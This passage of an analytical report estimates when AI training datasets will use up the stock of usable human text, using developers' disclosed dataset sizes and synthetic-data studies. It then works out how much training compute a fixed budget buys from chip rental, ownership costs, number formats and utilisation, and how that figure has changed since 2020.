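Two findings raised the earlier estimate of 10 trillion tokens. The RefinedWeb results showed that carefully filtered web text could replace curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. The repetition experiments raised it by another factor of 2 to 5, to between 100 and 250 trillion, not far from the new estimate of 300 trillion. With datasets growing 2.4 times a year, a stock 30 times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which accounts for the whole shift in the projected date from 2024 to 2028.

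The older forecast was right about demand but wrong about the stock of text. Meta released Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024, so a training dataset did pass 10 trillion tokens in the forecast year. Finnveden's 2020 guess in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* has held up better. He guessed that data would probably allow developers to scale at least ten times past the trillion words then attributed to Common Crawl, if there was economic interest. Llama 3's dataset was equivalent to about 12 trillion words.

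### What developers have disclosed

Villalobos and colleagues' 2024 forecast can now be compared with two more years of datasets. Most of the largest datasets that developers have described come from companies that release their models' parameters. In this table, the figures for models up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, and those for 2026 come from reports by two Chinese companies, the retailer JD.com (*JoyAI-LLM Flash*, 2026) and the AI developer DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The last column and the 2026 models' compute are calculated with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, using active parameters.

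| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | April 2026 | 20.7 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 7,700 |
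| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 |

The forecast was very accurate for a year, as the largest disclosed dataset grew by a factor of exactly 2.4 from Llama 3 to Alibaba's Qwen3. Growth then stopped, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dates to 24 April 2026, used slightly less text than Qwen3 had a year earlier. If growth had continued at 2.4 times a year, the largest dataset would have held 86 trillion tokens by then.

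Training datasets grew from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 to 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a factor of 2.2 in two years, or about 1.5 a year. DeepSeek's datasets grew faster, from 15 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 33 trillion sixteen months later, or a factor of 1.8 a year.

The table also shows why heavy overtraining did not exhaust the stock in 2025. Measured against a standard of 20 tokens per active parameter, JoyAI-LLM Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are overtrained by more than 100x, and Qwen3 by 80x. This standard is only a rough guide here, because it comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. These three models used relatively little training compute, whereas the 2025 scenario required a developer to overtrain by 100x with the compute of the very largest runs. The two models in the table that used the most compute are overtrained by only 2x and 5x.

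Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is four times the largest disclosed figure, but it appears to be inferred from compute rather than disclosed by OpenAI. Dividing the 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same row by 6 and by the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion. Some of the compute may have gone into later training that used little new text, so the figure is weak evidence of the dataset's size.

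Epoch AI's list also seems to mix units, with some rows in words and others in tokens. It gives 9 trillion for DBRX, a model by the software company Databricks, while Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens. The ratio is 0.75, a common conversion from tokens to words. Mixed units matter little across fifteen years of growth, but they can distort a comparison between two models.

The leading closed labs do not disclose dataset sizes. Epoch AI's list has no rows for Claude, Gemini or GPT-5, and its figure for GPT-4 is an estimate. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits what developers disclose about pretraining in 41 model releases, all of them models whose parameters anyone can download. Even DeepSeek, an open developer, gives the total number of tokens but names no specific datasets or licence sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap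 usage*.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by assuming compute-optimal training. At about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the square-root formula gives 13 trillion tokens. For Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives 41 trillion tokens, or 91 trillion with 5x overtraining. Both Grok 4 figures are probably too high because they assume that all the compute went into training on text. The closed labs may therefore be using somewhat larger datasets than those in the table, but there is no sign that they have reached 300 trillion tokens.

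### Recomputing the crossing

Starting from 33 trillion tokens in April 2026, the time to reach 300 trillion at 2.4 times a year is

log(300 ÷ 33) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 2.5 years

The table repeats this calculation for three growth rates and both ends of the 90 percent interval. The rate of 3.7 times a year is Epoch AI's more recent estimate for language datasets.

| Yearly growth | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
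|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | early 2029 | late 2031 | end of 2034 |
| 2.4 times (trend to 2024) | mid-2027 | late 2028 | early 2030 |
| 3.7 times (Epoch AI) | early 2027 | end of 2027 | late 2028 |

These dates are for a fixed stock of text. Kim and colleagues use a growth rate of 3 percent a year for web text, which would delay the 300 trillion crossing by about five months in the slowest case and about a month or less in the others.

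As of December 2026, the largest disclosed dataset is still less than an eighth of the effective stock, so the early end of the original interval now looks wrong. Developers who disclose their data seem more likely to reach the effective stock in the early 2030s than in 2028. Dataset growth of 3.7 times a year is hard to reconcile with anything they have published since April 2025.

But these developers are a poor test of the forecast, which is about the largest training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly two years older. The compute of leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, which under the square-root formula implies 2.2-fold annual growth in their data. If the closed labs' datasets have grown at that rate, the 2028 median could still be about right.

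The 300 trillion also includes a multiplier for repetition, so comparing a dataset with it can understate the share of good text that developers already have. Without the multiplier, the usable part of the indexed web is about 510 trillion × 0.2 ≈ 100 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens is equivalent to about a third of that, although the corpus includes code, scientific papers and other material that the web estimate may not cover.

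### Text beyond the public web

In 2020, Finnveden considered books, video and private documents as sources of text beyond Common Crawl. Books are valuable text, but they would add little. Finnveden's guess for Google Books comes to about 4.5 trillion tokens, which is under 5 percent of the usable web before repetition.

Finnveden estimated that all the speech on YouTube comes to around 1 trillion words, which is probably too low. People upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about 260 million hours a year. At 100 to 160 words a minute, that is 1.6 to 2.5 trillion words a year if someone is always talking. If speech fills a third of the time, ten years at this rate comes to 5 to 8 trillion words. Transcribing this speech would therefore add about as much text as books, or perhaps twice as much.

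Training on the pictures as well would add far more, but how much depends on a guess about how many tokens a picture is worth. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as 30 tokens of text and estimate 1,350 trillion tokens for all online video, but their inputs give a figure about three times as large. A trillion seconds a year for ten years at 30 tokens each is 300 trillion tokens for YouTube, where they have 100 trillion. Dividing 300 trillion by YouTube's 7 percent share of traffic gives over 4,000 trillion for all video. They seem to have used 10 tokens per second. They also call 30 an upper bound, because the useful information may be mostly in the speech, so even the corrected figure is a poor guide to what a language model would learn.

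The email figure in Finnveden's post is wrong by a much larger factor. Finnveden writes that people send 3 × 10¹⁰ emails a year, but Villalobos and colleagues cite over 300 billion a day, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ a year, which is more than 3,600 times as many. Most email is advertising, newsletters and other mass mailings. If 10 percent of messages are unique and have 50 words each, a year of email still holds about 625 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web. If 1 percent are unique, it holds about 60 trillion.

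Private text is the one source of human writing that could clearly exceed the public web in size. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that using both would delay full use of the available text by about a year and a half. They doubt this will happen because training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits, the text is probably lower in quality than web text, and it is split between competing companies.

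Paying people to write more text is possible but expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Synthetic text

AI models can write text for much less money than people can. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion words a year. Synthetic text could soon exceed the stock of human-written text, so the question is whether training on it helps.

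The most systematic evidence comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A small language model rewrote web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and also wrote new textbook chapters. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text, and models trained only on the textbooks did clearly worse. But on the larger datasets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

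This result does not justify multiplying the effective stock by 5 or 10. The comparison used unfiltered Common Crawl, and rewriting messy pages as clear prose gives some of the same benefit as quality filtering, which the effective stock already accounts for. The rewriting model also had its own training data, so it may have added knowledge that the pages did not contain. Synthetic text also worked less well with larger models than with larger datasets.

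A more cautious estimate counts each synthetic token as one extra token of ordinary usable text. If synthetic text makes up a share s of the dataset, then

total stock = human stock ÷ (1 − s)

If a third of a training dataset is synthetic, 300 trillion tokens of human text are enough for a dataset of 450 trillion tokens. Datasets would reach that size about six months after reaching 300 trillion if they grow 2.4 times a year, or a year after if they grow 1.5 times a year. If 60 percent is synthetic, the total is 750 trillion tokens, and the delays are about one year and a little over two years.

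A synthetic share of 60 percent is plausible, since JD.com's developers exceeded it in the middle stage of training JoyAI-LLM Flash, which concentrated on reasoning. Some of the synthetic text was rewritten web pages, and some was worked solutions to science and mathematics problems. The developers kept a solution only if its answer matched a known one or the majority of several attempts. Solutions generated and checked this way can add correct reasoning that nobody had written down. Villalobos and colleagues had already considered synthetic data most promising in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

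The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of human language and knowledge. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rewritten pages but did find the predicted pattern in mixtures with textbooks. Their experiments cover only one round of training on synthetic text, while the worst predictions are about many rounds. DeepSeek's developers filtered mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of their web data because of this risk. Such pages also inflate the raw count, because crawlers collect them along with everything else.

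If synthetic text works, datasets can grow past 300 trillion tokens, the most that usable human web text can supply even when repeated several times. A developer could pass that total with most of the human text still unused, or could use all the human text and keep adding synthetic text. Working out when datasets reach the limit of human text would then require the number of human tokens in each dataset, which developers seldom publish. The JoyAI-LLM Flash report, for example, gives the synthetic share for the middle stage of training but not for all 20.7 trillion tokens.

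## Working out how much compute a fixed budget buys

The compute a budget buys is the budget multiplied by the number of FLOP one dollar pays for. Finnveden's $1 billion line, at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and a footnote in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives the origin of that number. Finnveden started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which estimated when someone could afford to train an AI that would transform society. Hardware prices were one of its inputs, along with willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains. Finnveden took the FLOP-per-dollar value from Cotra's appendix and doubled it, because transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) seemed to make good use of their chips:

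1.2 × 10¹⁷ × 2 = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

The doubling looks generous. Cotra assumed that training achieves about a third of a chip's peak speed, so doubling it would give about two thirds. Google's researchers reported in their 2022 paper on PaLM that their own training run achieved 46 percent of peak, and they estimated 21 percent for GPT-3.

The result could still be about right, because it also depends on the price of renting chips. Nvidia's A100, released in May 2020, has a peak speed of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation it performs 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so Finnveden's figure corresponds to a rent of about $1.87 an hour. For the V100, the older chip that OpenAI used for GPT-3, the rent would have to be $0.75 an hour. The $1 billion line therefore fits a buyer using the newest chips of 2020 better than one using V100s.

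### Renting

Most people who need a FLOP-per-dollar figure can get it from the hourly rent of a chip:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ rent per hour

In late 2026 the data company Silicon Data put the rent at $3.08 an hour for an H100 and $7.21 for a B200, a chip from Nvidia's next generation. Their peak speeds for 16-bit numbers, the usual choice for training, are 989 × 10¹² and 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation:

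H100: 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 3.08 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

B200: 2,250 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 7.21 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast and costs about 2.3 times as much to rent. One would expect this if customers can use either chip and care mostly about compute per dollar. A budget of $1 billion buys about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on either chip, nearly twice Finnveden's 2020 figure. That is equivalent to renting about 16,000 B200s for a year.

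Nvidia's data sheets often give a chip's peak speed with sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications when the numbers in a network follow a certain pattern of zeros. For 16-bit numbers on an H100, that speed is 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Large training runs rarely use sparsity, so the right input is the "dense" speed, which is half as high.

### Which rent to use

In four indexes, the rent of a B200 in late 2026 ranges from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. A dollar buys 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the lowest rent and 3.6 × 10¹⁷ at the highest. On a budget of $1 billion, the difference is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B three times.

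Some of the disagreement comes from what each index maker counts as a price. The startup Ornn bases its index on completed transactions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Traders can buy futures and options tied to this index, and for that purpose a price someone has paid is much better than a seller's asking price.

Posted prices tend to be higher than transaction prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the two for mid-October. An index of transactions at neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, was $2.74 an hour for an H100. The median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. A dollar buys 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the advertised price and 5.2 × 10¹⁷ at the transaction price. The transaction price is probably the better guide for a training run, because large customers can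 usually negotiate a discount and a median of listings gives a small provider as much weight as a large one.

The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from the research firm SemiAnalysis describes an hourly average of prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and brokers, with more weight given to the largest clouds. The firm uses at most one price per provider each hour and rejects implausible jumps. For the H100 alone, it also mixes in surveys of contract prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that these surveys ask neoclouds and their customers about terms ranging from on-demand rental, with no commitment, to five years.

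An average price can hide a large change in the market. SemiAnalysis' H100 composite was $2.81 in December 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Over the same three months, on-demand H100s sold out, and the typical price range on longer contracts rose from $1.45–$2.00 to $2.00–$2.70. Someone using the composite would have concluded that a dollar bought as much compute as before, but new customers either paid considerably more or could not rent at all.

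S&P Global, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, started publishing prices for AI compute on 1 December 2026. Its Platts US GPU Compute service covers four Nvidia chips, the H100, H200, B200 and B300 (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). S&P gives an on-demand price and an interruptible price for each chip, both per chip-hour and per million tokens of output, which makes 16 prices a day. Interruptible rental is normally cheaper because the provider can take the chips back for another customer. A training run that is interrupted loses any work done since its last saved copy, so dividing a budget by the interruptible price overstates the compute a developer can use.

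Rental rates also need a date. In late November 2026, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Two indexes can differ just because one reflects such a change a few weeks before the other.

### Owning the chips

A company that buys its chips pays most of the cost at the start, and the calculation spreads this cost over the hours the chips will work:

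cost per hour = (server + networking) ÷ hours of working life + building per hour + electricity per hour

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ cost per hour

Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of its hardware price index gives a median asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per chip. The table shows the hourly cost of one of these chips over five years, or 43,800 hours. Every input except the server price is a round-number assumption that readers can replace.

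| Cost | Assumption | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $40,555 over five years | 0.93 |
| Networking and storage | A quarter of the server price | 0.23 |
| Building and cooling | $12,000 per kilowatt, 1.3 kilowatts per chip, over 15 years | 0.12 |
| Electricity | 1.3 kilowatts plus 25 percent for cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.13 |
| Total | | 1.41 |

At 40 percent utilisation and $1.41 an hour, a dollar buys 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2.2 times as much as it buys when renting at $3.08 an hour.

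The total leaves out the cost of capital. If the company has to earn or pay 10 percent a year on what it spends, the cost rises to about $1.89 an hour and the yield falls to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Including staff and repairs would lower the yield further. The chip's working life matters about as much as interest. If newer chips make the H100 not worth running after three years, the cost is about $2.18 an hour even without interest.

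Owning is still cheaper in these examples because the owner does the rental company's work and takes on its risks. A rental company's price has to cover interest, staff, the hours when nobody rents its chips, and the chance that rents will fall before it has recovered its costs. The company also wants a profit, and during a shortage it can charge far more than its costs. An owner avoids the markup but has to keep the chips busy. With interest at 10 percent, owning an H100 is cheaper than renting one at $3.08 an hour only if the chip is in use at least 60 percent of the time.

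The price of longer contracts shows how much of the rent is payment for risk. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects prices from the contracts of several neoclouds and gives them in dollars per megawatt of capacity per year. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so a megawatt runs roughly 560 chips. The last two columns of this table use 560 chips per megawatt to convert the prices to B200-hours and 16-bit FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

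| Commitment | Million dollars per megawatt-year | Dollars per B200-hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about 40 | 8.2 | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 3 years (IREN) | over 20 | over 4.1 | under 7.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 years (three contracts or averages) | 9.7–18.7 | 2.0–3.8 | 0.8–1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Build cost spread over 5 years | 8.6–11.4 | 1.8–2.3 | 1.4–1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The conversion is rough, because the contracts cover different chips and some of the megawatts may include cooling. But the short-contract price of $8.2 is within the range of the four B200 indexes, which suggests the error isn't large. A customer who commits for five years takes over much of the owner's risk and gets two to four times as much compute per dollar as one who commits for a few months.

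Contract length doesn't explain all of that difference. The lowest five-year price is from a deal that Microsoft and IREN announced in November 2025, before H100 contract prices rose. Five-year contracts signed in late 2026 might look less cheap.

Refurbished H100 servers cost $30,750 per chip, 24 percent less than new ones, according to Hashrate Index. A new server that lasts five years costs about $8,100 per chip per year, so a refurbished one has to last at least 3.8 years to cost no more per year.

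### What a chip price leaves out

Many published estimates of price-performance use only the chip's price. Epoch AI gives $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, or $0.59 an hour spread over five years. That would give 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, more than twice the ownership figure above and five times the rental figure. The chip price is useful for comparing chips, but it leaves out the rest of the server, the network, the building and the electricity.

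Performance per dollar also depends on whose costs are counted. Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, which include Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e had almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100 in late 2025. Epoch AI notes that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better than they would to an outside buyer. The advantage is smaller for a developer who rents TPUs from Google, because the rent includes Google's margin.

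### Number formats

Chips can do arithmetic faster on less precise numbers, because these have fewer bits to move and need simpler circuits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. On Nvidia's recent chips, halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed. The table repeats the rental calculation for each format, with the same rents and the same 40 percent utilisation.

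| Format | H100 peak (10¹² FLOP/s) | H100 FLOP per dollar | B200 peak (10¹² FLOP/s) | B200 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2,250 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 9.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4,500 | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 4-bit | not supported | – | 9,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The compute a fixed budget buys on a B200 at the same rent therefore varies by a factor of four, depending on numerical precision. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule counts operations regardless of their precision, so in principle a developer who trains in 4-bit numbers could afford a run four times as large.

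In practice the gain is smaller. Some steps of training need more precise numbers, and a chip that calculates twice as fast spends more of its time waiting for data. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for its V3 model in 8-bit numbers. It reported 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, to train 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens:

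6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip

DeepSeek's training achieved 35 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. Applying 40 percent utilisation to the 8-bit peak would have overestimated DeepSeek's compute by a factor of 2.3. Utilisation was low partly because the connections between chips were slow and partly because the model sends each token to different parts of the network on different chips. Even so, anyone who uses a faster format's peak in the formula should expect lower utilisation.

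Epoch AI tries to make chips comparable across number formats by multiplying peak speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about the same in 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) as in 8-bit ones (1,979 × 8). This method works only if speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, which isn't true of Nvidia's GB300. Its 4-bit peak is 1.5 times that of the GB200, but its dense 16-bit peak is the same. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, the GB300 has 32 percent more performance per dollar than the GB200. For a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers, it has about 12 percent less, because it costs more and runs no faster.

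### Utilisation and idle time

Forty percent utilization is a reasonable default for a large run in 16-bit numbers. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s, with the lowest figure in the stage with the longest inputs. PaLM reached 46 percent and GPT-3 only 21 percent. At 21 percent, an H100 rented for $3.08 an hour would provide 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, no more than Finnveden assumed in 2020.

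Developers normally measure these percentages while training is running, but they pay for the rest of the time as well. Meta gave a total of 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Its training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the average over all those hours was

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 35 percent

Interruptions account for some of the gap. In one stretch of 54 days, Meta counted 466 of them, mostly from faulty hardware, although training still ran for more than 90 percent of the time. An estimate for a whole budget should therefore use

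overall utilisation = utilisation while running × share of paid hours spent running

The share depends on how a developer gets its chips. A developer that rents on demand can stop paying between runs, so it loses only the time taken by interruptions. One that owns its chips or has a long contract also pays for idle weeks between runs. If a run achieves 40 percent utilisation and loses a tenth of its time to interruptions, and the chips are idle for a fifth of the contract, the overall utilisation is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 29 percent. At $7.21 an hour, a B200 then yields 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, compared with 4.5 × 10¹⁷ at 40 percent.

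For the same reason, the advantage of a cheap five-year contract shrinks if the customer can't use all the hours it pays for. A developer could use the spare hours for experiments or for running finished models, but then part of the budget doesn't go to the training run.

### What a FLOP-per-dollar figure should specify

Two people can use the same chip in the same month and get figures that differ by more than a factor of ten. A figure is usable only if its author gives:

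- the chip, and the date of the price;
- for a rent, whether it is a completed deal or a posted price, how long the customer commits for, and whether the provider can interrupt the job;
- for a purchase, whether the cost includes the server, networking, building, electricity and interest, and over how many years the author spreads it;
- the number format, and whether the peak speed is dense or sparse;
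- the utilisation, and whether it covers all the hours paid for or only those when training was running.

A B200 rented at $7.21 an hour, Silicon Data's late-2026 rate, provides 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for dense 16-bit arithmetic, assuming 40 percent utilisation and no idle hours.

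## How the compute a dollar buys has changed since 2020

Finnveden drew the $1 billion line at 2020 prices but expected it to move, because hardware was getting cheaper. How fast it would move was much less clear. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* lists several trends, each given as the number of years it takes for a dollar to buy ten times as much computing speed. The conversion to a yearly rate is

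yearly growth factor = 10^(1 ÷ years for a tenfold gain)

Cotra's best guess was a tenfold gain every 8 to 9 years, or 29 to 33 percent a year. The last column of the table extends each trend over the six years from late 2020 to late 2026.

| Trend | Years for a tenfold gain | Yearly growth | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 40–50 years | 3–4 | 78–115% | 32–100 times |
| Past 5 years, fused multiply-add | about 5 | 58% | 16 times |
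| Cotra's forecast | 8–9 | 29–33% | 4.6–5.6 times |
| Past 12 years, release prices | about 12 | 21% | 3.2 times |
| Past 9 years, active prices | 17 | 15% | 2.3 times |

A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these multiplications and additions. A chip's release price is its price at launch, and its active price is what sellers charge for it at a given time.

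The fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of more than 40 after six years, so extrapolating from 2020 could support a wide range of answers. Finnveden thought progress faster than Cotra's forecast was plausible, because chips could become more specialised and the longest trend was so steep, but was "pretty uncertain". The bottom row came closest to the actual change in rents.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

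In 2022 Epoch AI published a study of 470 graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Most AI developers use GPUs for training. The researchers merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates, and fitted a trend to the chips' peak 32-bit speed per dollar. They also fitted trends to three smaller groups of chips.

| GPUs included | Number | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Yearly growth |
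|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Those with 16-bit speeds | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |
| Those used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |

The result for all 470 GPUs almost exactly matches Cotra's forecast of a doubling every 2.5 years around 2025. Cotra thought this would be an acceleration, since the doubling time between 2008 and 2018 had seemed to be three or four years. In Epoch AI's data, however, the 2.5-year pace had already lasted for fifteen years.

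The chips used in machine learning seem to have improved faster, but the intervals overlap. Epoch AI suggests the difference could also arise because AI researchers switched from mediocre chips to the best ones as their budgets grew. That would raise the trend for the chips they used even if hardware in general improved no faster. Finnveden's 58 percent for fused multiply-adds is also in doubt, because it came from a 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal that Epoch AI criticises for having only nine data points.

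A weakness of the 2022 study is that every model counts once, whether its maker sold a million or hardly any. Epoch AI's 2026 study weights chips by sales instead. It covers 24 types of AI chip and calculates, for each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025,

performance per dollar = total peak performance of the chips sold ÷ total spent on them

A chip therefore affects the average in proportion to how much buyers spend on it. Google's TPU v6e had by far the best performance per dollar at the end of 2025, but it accounted for under 3 percent of spending, so it barely moved the average. Performance here is measured in bit-operations per second (operations per second times bits per number).

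In constant 2025 dollars, the fitted trend is for the compute a dollar buys to grow 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate is 36 to 66 percent a year. For a budget that stays at $1 billion instead of rising with consumer prices, the better figure is 45 percent a year, which is not adjusted for inflation.

Hardly any quarter matched the average, though. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year after that. The spending shares, calculated from its quarterly figures, show why. In the last column, an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

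| Quarter | Spending on H100 and H200 | Spending on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

For a year and a half, most of the money went to the same product, whose price fell only slightly. About a tenth of spending in 2024 also went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300, close relatives of the B200), and average performance per dollar more than doubled in about fifteen months. By the end of 2025 the switch was nearly complete and growth had nearly stopped again, at only 2 or 3 percent in the last quarter.

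The 49 percent describes one change of generation. Its interval reflects how much the twelve quarters scatter around the fitted line, and it can't be used to predict how much the next generation will improve or when it will arrive. Calculating the rate from only the first and last quarters, instead of fitting a line, gives 40 percent a year.

The bit-operation measure also overstates the GB300's performance, since the chip is no faster than the GB200 at 16-bit arithmetic. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed and refitting to the same quarters lowers the trend from 49 to about 40 percent a year, which is still faster than Cotra's forecast.

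For Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, the compute a dollar buys grew 46 percent a year from the first quarter to the last, faster than for all chips together. So the growth doesn't come from Google's and Amazon's chips, which Epoch AI prices at cost.

### Rents rose instead

According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose almost 40 percent, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 40 percent utilisation, the compute a dollar bought fell from 8.4 × 10¹⁷ to 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so a dollar bought them no more compute than before.

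On-demand prices followed, rising by 15 to 20 percent from January 2026 for A100s, H100s and B200s at neoclouds, after rents had fallen for every chip in 2025. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who heads Silicon Data, recalls that people had expected rents to keep falling forever. The increases continued over the summer. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, fluctuating between the mid-$2 range and over $3 during those thirty days.

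Silicon Data's H100 and B200 rental price indexes both rose 57 percent over the year to November 2026, which cut the compute a dollar buys on either chip by 36 percent. In late 2026 the indexes stood at $3.08 an hour for the H100 and $7.21 for the B200, which implies prices of about $1.96 and $4.60 a year earlier.

The industry had not expected rents to rise. Silicon Data also publishes a forward curve, which gives the prices the industry expects to pay for on-demand chips at later dates. In November 2025, the curve implied that the rent for a B200 would fall about 15 percent over the next year, to $3.91. The actual rent was 84 percent above that forecast, so $1 billion rented 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 instead of the 8.3 × 10²⁶ the curve implied.

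By April expectations had changed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the curve showed long-term contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay more than the current rate to be sure of getting chips later. Long contracts have since become relatively cheaper. According to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, on-demand rents for the B200 rose 28 percent from May to November 2026, while rents on 12-month contracts rose 22 percent and those on 24-month contracts 14 percent. Customers who commit for two years seem to be betting that at least part of the increase won't last. The unsold servers and falling rents that The Information reported in late November suggest they could be right, but a few weeks of lower prices aren't much evidence.

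### How hardware can improve while rents rise

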